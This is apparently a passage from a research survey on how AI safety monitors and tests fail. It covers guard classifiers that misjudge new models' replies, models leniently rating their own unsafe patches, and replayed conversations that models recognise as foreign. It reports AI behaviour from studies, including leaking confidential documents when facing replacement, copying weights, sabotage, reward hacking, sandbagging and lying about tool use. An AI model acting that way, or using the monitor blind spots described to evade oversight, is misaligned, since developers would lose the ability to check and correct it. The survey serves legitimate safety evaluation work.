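Here π(y_t) is the policy's probability of the token that comes next, and the inner sum over the vocabulary is the average probability of a token the policy samples. The weight is therefore close to 1 for typical on-policy text. It was above 0.9 for most policies' own answers and usually below 0.6 for answers from other sources. The weight reduces the influence on the DPO loss of answers the policy is unlikely to give, but it does not exactly correct for training on text the policy did not write.

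The effect of the weighting depended heavily on the policy. When Gemma 9B rewrote Qwen's answers in its own style, ordinary DPO on the rewritten answers gave 68.4% on AlpacaEval 2, no better than training on Gemma's own answers. Adding the weights raised this to 75.7%. When Llama was trained on answers that began with a few of Qwen's words, weighting lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result from 50.6% to 37.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Llama forgot earlier skills under this method, but did not test that explanation. The drop is surprisingly large, because the average weight of those answers was about 0.9, which should have changed the loss only slightly.

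## Monitors that classify outputs or judge their own actions

Developers can apply a text classifier, such as a reward model, to a new language model without retraining the classifier. They usually train it on public datasets, synthetic conversations or older models' replies, and its accuracy can fall when users' prompts or the model's replies change. Some developers instead ask the model to judge its own actions. That model is fully familiar with the style of the text it monitors, but it can be more lenient when an action is presented as its own.

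### When the prompts change

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or harmful. They used OpenAI's moderation data (2022) and ToxicChat (2023) only to test how the guard models classify prompts, and needed other datasets for replies.

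New prompts can cause false alarms even if the model answering them stays the same. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused little ordinary traffic and wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but they wrongly flagged 26.05% of those from the much harder GPQA. Larger classifiers generally did better. New prompts can also increase missed attacks. In Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the best guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones.

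A guard meant to classify replies may be classifying prompts instead. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested for this with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. Their first guard classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. A guard that ignored the replies would get exactly one reply right in every pair, while random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

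The guard scores a reply token by token as it arrives. In its training data, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so training required it to flag them after seeing almost nothing except the prompt. Lenin and colleagues then trained it on 106,043 further replies, including many that start harmlessly and turn harmful later. Combining the two versions raised the average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

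*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found a similar bias in the best guard it tested, which was more likely to call a reply harmful if the prompt was harmful, whatever the reply contained.

A guard that judges the prompt instead of the response can make a safer model look as bad as the one it replaces. If the old model complied with most harmful requests and the new one refuses most of them, the guard would raise about as many alarms as before, but most would now be false.

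### When another model writes the replies

In tests by Liu and colleagues, the F1 of Meta's Llama Guard 3 ranged from 60.0 on replies by Llama 2 to 91.2 on replies by a model called Starling. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the replies, from 17 to 37 percentage points. A developer who sets a threshold on one model's replies may therefore get quite different results on another's.

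The range in F1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because F1 depends on how common harmful replies are, just as it depended earlier on how common hallucinations were. A guard that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones scores 0.90 if half the replies are harmful, but 0.64 if one in ten is. A guard's F1 can therefore fall when a model refuses more often, even if no single reply is harder to judge.

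*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) avoids this problem by using equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and attack. People labelled 6,642 replies from four models. On replies to harmful requests with no added attack, the widely used HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold did not help much. Another judge, JailJudge, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack.

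These figures do not measure accuracy on everyday traffic, because the researchers saved labelling effort by keeping only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, so every harmless reply left in the test was one that the other judge had misclassified. The difference between Llama and Gemma still suggests that it matters which model wrote the replies, at least for borderline cases.

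*ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard on 7,000 examples of written reasoning from four open models, then tested it on new reasoning from those models and from four commercial models absent from the training data. People labelled all the test examples. The table gives F1 scores for this guard and three others. GPT-4o and Qwen received the researchers' instructions but no extra training.

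| Guard | Four open models | Four commercial models | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield, 3 billion parameters | 91.8 | 81.4 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 80.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.0 | 82.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.2 | 33.7 | 22.5 |

The trained guard lost about 10 points, but GPT-4o and Qwen, which had not learned from either group, also lost 7 or 8. Most of the drop therefore probably occurred because the commercial models' reasoning is harder to judge or because the share of harmful examples was different. Unfamiliarity with the commercial models could explain only the remaining 3 or 4 points or so. The trained guard still did about as well as two much larger models.

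The kind of text can matter more. In a smaller test with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, Li and colleagues compared how well classifiers handled final answers and reasoning from the same model. Llama Guard 4's F1 fell from 44.7 on Grok 3's answers to 29.3 on its reasoning. The reasoning was longer, and a safe conclusion could follow a harmful step.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) came closer than these tests to changing only the style. A language model rewrote 100 replies, half of them harmful, as lists, news items or stories, and a person who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form (12%) and 18 when they were rewritten as stories (36%). WildGuard, the most accurate guard on the originals, went from missing 2% to missing 12%.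 Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harmful replies when they were stories, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Rewriting the replies as lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four guards tested, so an unfamiliar style is not always harder to judge.

### Training a monitor on outside text

Developers can train a monitor on text that resembles a deployed model's replies without collecting any real ones. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) did this for a health-advice detector in *Backprompting*. They had Llama 3.1 8B guess what question each text in a public dataset might answer, then write a new answer to that question. They tested detectors on 5,000 real samples from a company's AI system, only eight of which contained health advice.

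| Training text | False alarms | Advice missed |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 3.88% | 1 of 8 |
| Llama's versions | 2.46% | 0 of 8 |
| Public health texts, Llama's versions of general texts | 0.70% | 3 of 8 |

The number of missed cases can be calculated from the published accuracies and false-alarm rates. The third detector has the lowest false-alarm rate, but this may be a result of how its training data was built. All its examples of health advice came from public datasets, while Llama wrote the general texts, which were all harmless. The detector may therefore have learned that text written by a language model is usually harmless. On a real system, this would reduce false alarms but also make it miss advice. Eight cases are far too few to confirm this, but on a separate benchmark the detector also found only 72% of the advice, a smaller share than the other two found.

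Outside text can be very useful when it teaches the right distinction. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models on synthetic chats labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. They then asked the models whether AI agents in transcripts had taken dangerous actions. Training on the chats gave 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts did. When some agent transcripts were available, adding up to 14 times as many chats still helped.

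The trained models had more trouble with familiar text but a new question. When asked "is the user French?" about harmful chats like those they had trained on, they tended to answer yes. Further training on general instructions largely fixed this.

Developers can also watch for changes after deployment. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes an alarm that monitors a classifier's scores for changes. It detected the change in 17 of 20 test runs, although the researchers chose when to introduce the new text, which consisted of real jailbreak attempts. The alarm could not detect successful attacks built to fool one classifier, because their scores looked just like those for safe text.

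### Self-attribution bias

Coding agents often review their own changes, and other agents may be asked whether their next action is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appears as something they have just done. Unlike studies of self-preference, this one keeps the text the same and changes only its place in the conversation, so differences in style or quality can't explain the result.

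The researchers varied the place of the action and its author independently. The action could appear in one of three places:

- in a user's message in a new conversation, which served as the baseline
- in the same reply as the rating
- in an earlier assistant turn, followed by a request to rate it

The author could be the model giving the rating, another model or a person. The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. All ten are older than today's leading models.

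In the code correctness task, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated their correctness. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. In the code risk task, the researchers planted fake maintainer comments in the code with requests for something unsafe, such as an insecure database query. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.

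One set of computer-use tasks had 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the other set, a model facing replacement handled a company's email and could leak confidential documents.

For each action i, the bias is the difference between two ratings:

Δ(i) = r_self(i) − r_base(i)

Here r_base is the rating the model gives an action in a new conversation, and r_self is the rating it gives when the action appears as its own. On a correctness scale, a positive Δ means the model is more lenient towards itself.

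If Δ were the same for every patch, a new threshold would correct for it, but the researchers found that scores rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones. When GPT-5 judged its own code, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and 0.89 when it was in the same reply. GPT-5 therefore rated a wrong patch above a correct one in about 1% of pairs in a new conversation and about 11% in the same reply.

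An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging code, so the wrong patches were probably easy to spot. GPT-5 could recognize these mistakes, since it judged the same patches almost perfectly in a new conversation. Its lower scores in the other two formats therefore can't come from repeating the misunderstanding that caused the mistakes.

The bias also affected decisions. In one setting, it made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted instructions. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently change its bias when rating harmful code.

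### Telling the model that it is the author

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote an action had little effect on the bias. They presented insecure patches in a new conversation and changed only the stated author, attributing the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. For a given model, the average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn, with no statement about authorship.

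Removing the author's name therefore does not solve the problem. The text's position cannot fully explain the bias, because another model's patch in the same position often produced little or no bias. The model seems to respond to a combination of the text's placement in the assistant's turn and some property of text it wrote itself. That property may be the high probability that models assign to their own text, though the study did not look for a mechanism.

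### Why tests on fixed examples mislead

If a developer tests whether a coding agent can review its own patches by using patches that someone else wrote, the test can completely miss the agent's bias toward its own work. For convenience, the developer might collect labelled patches from people or other models, place each one in the assistant's turn and ask the agent for a rating. The format is the same as in deployment, but the agent isn't judging its own work, so it may do very well despite the bias.

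Khullar and colleagues found this pattern in their code correctness task. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own, the AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attribution formats, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for GPT-5. This comparison alone can't rule out that Claude is simply the better reviewer, but the researchers also had models rate one another's patches, and the bias was concentrated in cases where a model reviewed patches it had written.

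The error also affects the choice of threshold. Suppose wrong patches by other models get an average correctness rating of 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the developer blocks everything rated below 5. In the test, the monitor would block about 91% of wrong patches. If it rates the agent's own wrong patches 1.5 points higher on average, it will block only 63% of them. The developer would have no reason to suspect this from the test results.

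In the format with an earlier turn, Khullar and colleagues saved each model's patch and inserted it into a later conversation, and the bias still appeared. A fixed set of recorded outputs can therefore work if the monitored model wrote them, at least until the model is updated.

In some cases, the bias also appeared with text the model had not written. The 200 computer-use scenarios were all prepared in advance, yet placing the actions in the model's turn still shifted the ratings noticeably. Some models also showed the bias when rating harmful code or stories about ethical dilemmas that other models had written. A test on outside examples can therefore reveal the bias, but passing it is not evidence that the bias is absent.

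Ratings of prepared essays were much less consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient when an essay was presented as its own, while Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher. Seven of the ten models were harsher on average. A developer who tested only on these essays might conclude that most models judge themselves too strictly, even though the coding tasks showed the opposite.

### Judging in a new conversation

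The simplest remedy is to copy the action and the relevant transcript into a user's message in a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse what was already computed for the agent's own conversation. But in the code correctness task, it restored the AUROC to 0.99 without changing the model. It may also help detect lies, since models judged other AIs' honesty better than their own.

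The monitor may not need to be a different model. A control experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a judge with the same weights as the writer did not favour the writer's text. A different model may still be a better reviewer, but using one brings back the problem of unfamiliar replies.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested new conversations on a more ordinary task. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of work (code, documents and presentation scripts), each with five inserted errors. Its F1 was 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a new conversation and 21.7% when it reviewed the work a second time in the conversation that had produced it. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from the score in a new conversation.

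This weak result is consistent with the larger effect on code patches. Claude wrote the original texts, but the errors were inserted afterwards, so they were not Claude's own mistakes. If self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's own mistakes, a test with inserted errors should understate the benefit of a new session. However, Song cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output, though they corrected the same errors when they came from outside.

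A proper test of a self-monitor needs bad actions by the model itself, which are often rare. The planted comments in the code risk task can supply them by leading the model to write unsafe patches that it then reviews. But these patches are deliberately provoked, and the study did not cover long tasks with many turns, where an agent may have much more of its own work in its context.

It is also unclear whether the bias affects probes such as the *Telling FIBS* detectors, which use activations on a prefilled answer instead of the agent's own verdict. Running the probes on the same action in the agent's conversation and in a new one would show whether the activations change along with the ratings.

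## Red-team datasets and tests that replay recorded conversations

Developers use recorded text to test the main model as well as its monitors. When they train a new model, they often test it on prompts and conversations collected from older models. How well this works depends on what the recordings contain.

### Three kinds of red-team dataset

The simplest red-team datasets contain only prompts. The model under test writes its own replies, so the replies are on-policy and only the choice of prompts can become outdated. Testers tend to keep prompts that made an earlier model misbehave, and these may miss the new model's weaknesses.

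Other datasets pair each prompt with another model's reply, usually with a label such as "harmful". Developers use them to train or test monitors and probes. The labels can stay correct for years, because instructions for making a poison are harmful whoever wrote them. But a new model may refuse in different words, or fail in ways that none of the recorded replies show.

The third kind contains whole conversations. The tester gives the new model the first part of a conversation and has it write the next turn. The user's messages become outdated along with the assistant's, because each one responds to what the old model said. For example, an attacker may spend three messages arguing against a refusal that the new model would never have given.

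| Contents | What the tested model writes | What becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The whole reply | Which prompts are difficult |
| Prompts and another model's replies | Often nothing | The wording of the replies and the mix of failures |
| Whole conversations | The next turn | The earlier replies and the user's responses to them |

### Fixed prompts and new ones

*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes three ways fixed prompts lose their value. Developers fix the failures that the prompts used to trigger, the prompts leak into training data, and attackers find new methods. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests that a model could also improve its score by learning a test's format, without seeing its questions. Computer security has had this problem before, when researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the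 early 1990s for over a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years.

One sign that a safety test is outdated is that nearly every model passes it. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) report average accuracies of at least 99% and 97.5% on the safety tests of two widely used frameworks. They built a replacement by having a language model write new prompts based on documented AI incidents, then selecting those that were difficult, varied and unlike the old ones. They gave the most weight to prompts on which models disagreed.

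The rankings of 24 models on the old and new safety tests were almost unrelated. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.016. If there are no ties, this means that 49% of model pairs, or (1 + τ)/2, have the same order in both rankings.

The main cause was that the average mixed two different abilities, not the age of the prompts. Seven of the nine old tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, and the other two measured whether its output contained harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, which means that about 84% of pairs had the same order. Fixed prompts therefore ranked the models fairly well when all the tests measured refusal.

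On the new prompts, Google's Gemma 3 models became less safe with size, from 93.8% for the smallest to 85.5% for the largest, while the old tests showed a gap of only 1.1 points. Some of the wider gap comes from the selection process, which favoured prompts that separate models.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, measured how often different test sets produce harmful replies. Starting from 200 harmful requests, they ran existing attacks on four small development models and kept the prompts that succeeded against the most models. They then tried these prompts on ten other models.

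| Test set | Average share of harmful replies | Share of starting requests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Four existing fixed sets | 18–63% | 98–100% |
| New attacks, without selection | 49–70% | 94–99% |
| New attacks, selected for success | 82% | 78% |
| New attacks, selected for success and coverage | 80% | 100% |

The rates of harmful replies measure how well a test finds failures, not how often ordinary users would encounter one. A developer who used only the weakest fixed set would see harmful replies to 18% of prompts and might conclude that the models were fairly safe. Prompts selected on four small models also worked on larger and newer ones, which is more informative because it means a test can find a model's failures without being written for that model.

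In both studies, every model received the same new prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue against generating separate attacks for each model, because the prompts and often the computing budgets then differ, and small changes in setup can greatly alter the success rate. Separate attacks may still be better for a developer who wants to find one model's failures and does not need to compare it with others.

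### Whether a model notices inserted text

Another problem with tests that include recorded replies is that the model may notice it did not write them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this ability in eight models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model that rejects an inserted plan to seize power may be objecting to the plan itself rather than noticing that it was inserted, so the study used 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven phrasings, which left between 346 and 673 questions per model.

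They then inserted text that argued for the answer the model did not prefer, in one of three places:

- in the model's reasoning, cut off in the middle of a sentence
- at the start of its reply, for about 25 words
- in an earlier turn, as a complete reply, after which the user asked for a final answer

After the model responded, the researchers asked it whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and counted a "yes" as detection. They separately recorded whether the model's final answer departed from the inserted position, which they called resistance.

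Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged a reply it had written itself. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and its 100% accuracy on its own replies, was therefore about 55% to 68%. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none of the insertions.

Detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 across models and conditions. When the insertion was at the start of the reply, Opus flagged it but still went along with it in 28% of trials. When the insertion was in an earlier turn, Opus returned to its usual answer without flagging anything, also in 28% of trials. A test that measures only whether the model says it noticed the insertion would miss this unflagged resistance.

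Detection and resistance also had different causes. In the main tests, each model wrote its own insertions, following an instruction to argue for a given answer. When another model rephrased them, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mostly on whether the text argued against the model's usual answer. When it did, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher.

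Detection also depended heavily on the question. The standard question required an immediate answer, but when Wang and colleagues let Opus reason first, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96% in one comparison. A warning in the system prompt raised detection and resistance but also made Opus abandon some positions it had actually taken. In untampered conversations with an earlier turn, such reversals rose from 1% to 12%.

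### Longer transcripts

Safety testers often want to know whether a model that has started to misbehave would continue. Waiting for a model to misbehave naturally can take too long, so they place the model late in a transcript of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues used 500 transcripts, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which an AI agent did things such as sabotaging research or copying model weights without permission. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said afterward that it had not written the earlier turns.

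This figure has no control for false positives, because the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus had done such things itself. If Opus always denies writing transcripts that show serious misconduct, it would do well on this test even if it couldn't tell who wrote them.

A control is possible with harmless transcripts. Researchers had six models produce coding work and conversations, then asked models whether they had written a given transcript. The table shows balanced accuracy with the original wording of the question.

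| Model | Coding transcripts | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 74% |

The two models' results are reversed, so neither can reliably recognize its own work in general. The wording of the question mattered here too. Opus's accuracy on coding transcripts fell to 52% when it was invited to reason first, although reasoning had helped on the preference questions.

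GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim coding transcripts as their own when the work had succeeded than when it had failed. In one case Gemini claimed to remember "the whole thinking process" behind a fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written.

The testing software also gave Opus clues that some transcripts were not its own. When it reloaded saved conversations, it added tags containing message identifiers to GPT-5.2's replies. The tags did not appear in the normal transcript viewer, but Opus received them and sometimes cited them as evidence. After the researchers removed them, the share of chats that Opus attributed to someone else fell from 34% to 10%. On coding transcripts the share rose slightly, from 43% to 51%, but there were only 47 of these.

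To compare models on the same material, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public datasets and replaced one assistant turn in each, usually with another model's text. They asked 14 models how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. Three older GPT models scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious than the replacements.

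The tested models had not written the original turns either, so this test measures whether a model detects a change of author within a conversation. In one example, a formal list of resources appeared among short, casual replies. When the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of cases.

### What a good test result is worth

In the test with misaligned transcripts, GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models may be better aligned, but they may also be better at recognizing that someone else wrote the transcript or that the situation is a test. A model might refuse to continue another author's misconduct and still continue its own.

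The possible error is large. Let c be the share of transcripts in which a model continues the misconduct, and d the share that it recognizes as foreign. If it never continues a transcript that it recognizes, its rate on the others is

c / (1 − d)

With c = 6% and d = 88%, this is 50%, so a model that fails 6% of the time in the test could fail half the time when it believes it wrote the earlier turns. This is a worst case, because a model that says "not me" when asked may not have considered the question while acting.

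Replayed misconduct can also make a test too harsh. A well-behaved model might never reach the situation on its own, and a long record of bad actions may lead it to continue them. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself elsewhere once it believed it had begun one.

Much of the apparent awareness may well be a response to style and artefacts. For closed models such as Opus, the researchers had to put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, between tags that Opus rarely uses when answering casual questions. Opus cited such unusual structure in 97% of its explanations for flagging these insertions. Its highest detection rates may therefore partly reflect an unrealistic format.

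Better imitation also removed most of the effect. When the model writing the insertions first saw five of its own normal answers, Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the start of a reply, and from 9% to 0% for an earlier turn.

A further experiment suggests that a model can behave well without detecting inserted text. On 331 questions about ethics and about goals such as gaining power, Opus resisted inserted reasoning 87% of the time, compared with 49% on the harmless questions. Its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. It usually treated the inserted position as a leading question or its own mistake. The questions were short, though, and the results may differ when a model works as an agent on a long task.

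This evidence suggests the problem is easier to fix, but it doesn't make existing tests valid. A hidden tag can spoil a result as much as real self-recognition can. Testers can inspect the exact text sent to the model, match the insertions to the model's style, and report how often it denies writing the inserted turns and how often it denies writing its own. For serious misconduct, they usually won't have the second rate.

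### Replaying real conversations up to the last reply

Models can also recognize a test from its task or format, even if nobody has inserted text. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists making tests more like real use among possible remedies. OpenAI does this by starting from real ChatGPT conversations. Three of its researchers described an early version, called production evaluations, in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, described the method in detail in June 2026.

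To forecast how often an unreleased model will fail, some developers sample recent conversations with the current model from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts failures such as lying about tool use. After the release, they apply the same grader to real traffic to check the forecast.

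The main comparison was with a fixed set of difficult prompts. In the GPT-5.4 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI explains that it introduced this set because models had nearly mastered the earlier tests, and that it built the set around situations its existing models did not yet handle well. In 13 cases where a failure's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 with a new model, the replay method predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the fixed prompts in 7. The gap was narrower when smaller changes were included, with the replay method correct in 20 of 27 cases and the fixed prompts in 16.

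A fixed set of prompts can miss a change between models. The real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Both models had a failure rate of zero on the fixed prompts, while the replay method correctly predicted a rise.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming each failure would be as common as it was with GPT-5.2. Replaying conversations was more useful for failures whose rates changed substantially.

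The earlier turns in a replayed conversation come from an older model. Williams and colleagues estimated how much this matters by having GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and to conversations from its own. In an otherwise perfect simulation, using the older conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test software and the real product caused much larger errors. For instance, the tests underestimated calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

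The factor of 2.5 reflects changes in what users asked as well as in which model wrote the earlier replies. It also comes from two models in the same series, which probably write alike. The effect could be larger if the new model's style or abilities were very different.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a much wider gap between the recorded conversations and the models being tested. They replayed about 100,000 public conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, using recent models to write the last reply. For three GPT-5-series models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In the old conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although this failure was new with that model.

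These results suggest that old context can often still reveal new failures, but they are a weak test of how an older model's replies affect the results, because about 67% of the conversations had at most two user messages and therefore at most one earlier reply. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting whether a task was complete.

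When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% for transcripts from traditional tests. However, GPT-5.2 had written both the earlier turns and the last reply in the replayed conversations, so the result does not show whether a new model would notice an older model's turns. GPT-5.2 was also asked whether the transcripts were tests, not whether they contained inserted text.

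For coding agents, replaying is harder because the new model may run commands that the old one never ran. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original transcript, the code as it was at the time and a database of past responses. When a model was shown a real and a simulated transcript and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these resources, the simulated transcript was chosen only 11.6% of the time.

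The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how a conversation with the new model would have developed over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so the company still uses prompts written to provoke them.

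## Ways of producing the data and how they compare

Some failures are too rare to appear in replayed conversations, so OpenAI writes prompts to provoke them. Developers building a detector face the same shortage of examples. They can search for natural cases, put the model under pressure, instruct it to misbehave, force or edit its replies, or use another model's text. The easier methods supply more examples, but they tend to add cues that a detector can learn instead of the behaviour.

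| Method | Main cost | Quality of the labels | What a detector may learn instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural cases | Searching and reviewing many transcripts | The act is often clear, the motive less so | Whatever the search looked for |
| Pressure | Designing scenarios and checking beliefs | Doubtful if the model plays a part or changes its belief | The threat or incentive in the prompt |
| Instruction | Low, if the model complies | Compliance is clear, intent to mislead is not | The instruction, or mentions of it in the reasoning |
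| Forced or edited replies | Very low | Good if the text alone settles the label | Marks of the edit |
| Another model's text | Very low, and reusable for many models | Good for harm, poor for beliefs | The other model's style, if it wrote only one class |

### Natural cases

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) illustrates how much work it takes to collect natural cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. Only about 170 show unprompted misbehaviour. Most of these involve reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by breaking or sidestepping the rules of a task. METR found no unprompted examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe.

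The search method also affects which cases enter the data. METR looked for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack", so it could easily have missed a failed attempt to cheat that contained no such words. In a later evaluation of GPT-5, METR's monitors missed a few obvious cases that it found by other means.

The harmless examples need review too. METR presumed that 8,229 transcripts were harmless without checking them all, and estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect detector would give its highest scores to the 6% that contain misbehaviour. If a developer set the detector's threshold so that 1% of these transcripts exceeded it, and known misbehaviour scored about the same as the misbehaviour in these transcripts, the detector would catch only about one case in six. METR avoided this problem by testing its monitors only on reviewed transcripts.

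Data can also come from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an evaluation of 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset of coding sessions. Such transcripts have an advantage over staged tests, which the model might recognize. But Smith and colleagues warn that natural deception can be even harder to label than staged deception, because it has more possible explanations. A model that alters a failing test may be trying to fool its user, or may only be repeating a habit that training rewarded.

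A few kinds of natural falsehood are easy to collect. For example, models developed in China often repeat government positions on politically sensitive subjects. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues sampled answers to 90 questions on these subjects until they had at least 100 truthful and 100 deceptive answers from each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, and the researchers kept only the clearest cases. Their detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, though borderline answers would presumably have been harder to classify.

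### Pressure and instructions

A model under pressure still writes its own reply, but the reply may be mislabeled. In one test, the user asked Gemma 3 27B for a single-letter answer and said that a correct one would help build a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so on purpose to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues doubt that this was an attempt to deceive, since Gemma revealed what it was doing. The prompt came from an early version of the Liars' Bench dataset on lying to prevent harm, and Cooney and colleagues also report label noise in that setting.

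Pressure can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. In less plausible scenarios, such as guarding a secret facility under the White House, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity when told it could stop role-playing. Telling a model this could help other researchers distinguish role-play from a changed belief, although a model might ignore it and keep lying.

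*Telling FIBS* includes a more careful design. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. An answer that the model gives less than 74% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing this check. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and sampled up to 16 replies, looking for one that followed the hint and one that did not. The same model wrote both replies to the same prompt, so neither the author nor the prompt could reveal the label. The method left between 197 and 601 questions per model.

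A model might follow a hint because it finds the hint convincing. The researchers partly avoided this problem by testing their probes on a follow-up question, such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" If the hint changed the answer, a "yes" is false even if the model believes its new answer.

Instructing models to misbehave produces examples faster. METR obtained 1,505 transcripts by using system prompts that told models to sabotage tasks, refuse them or otherwise underperform. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the sandbagging runs because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models followed the instructions much less often. Instructing models to reward hack did not work very well.

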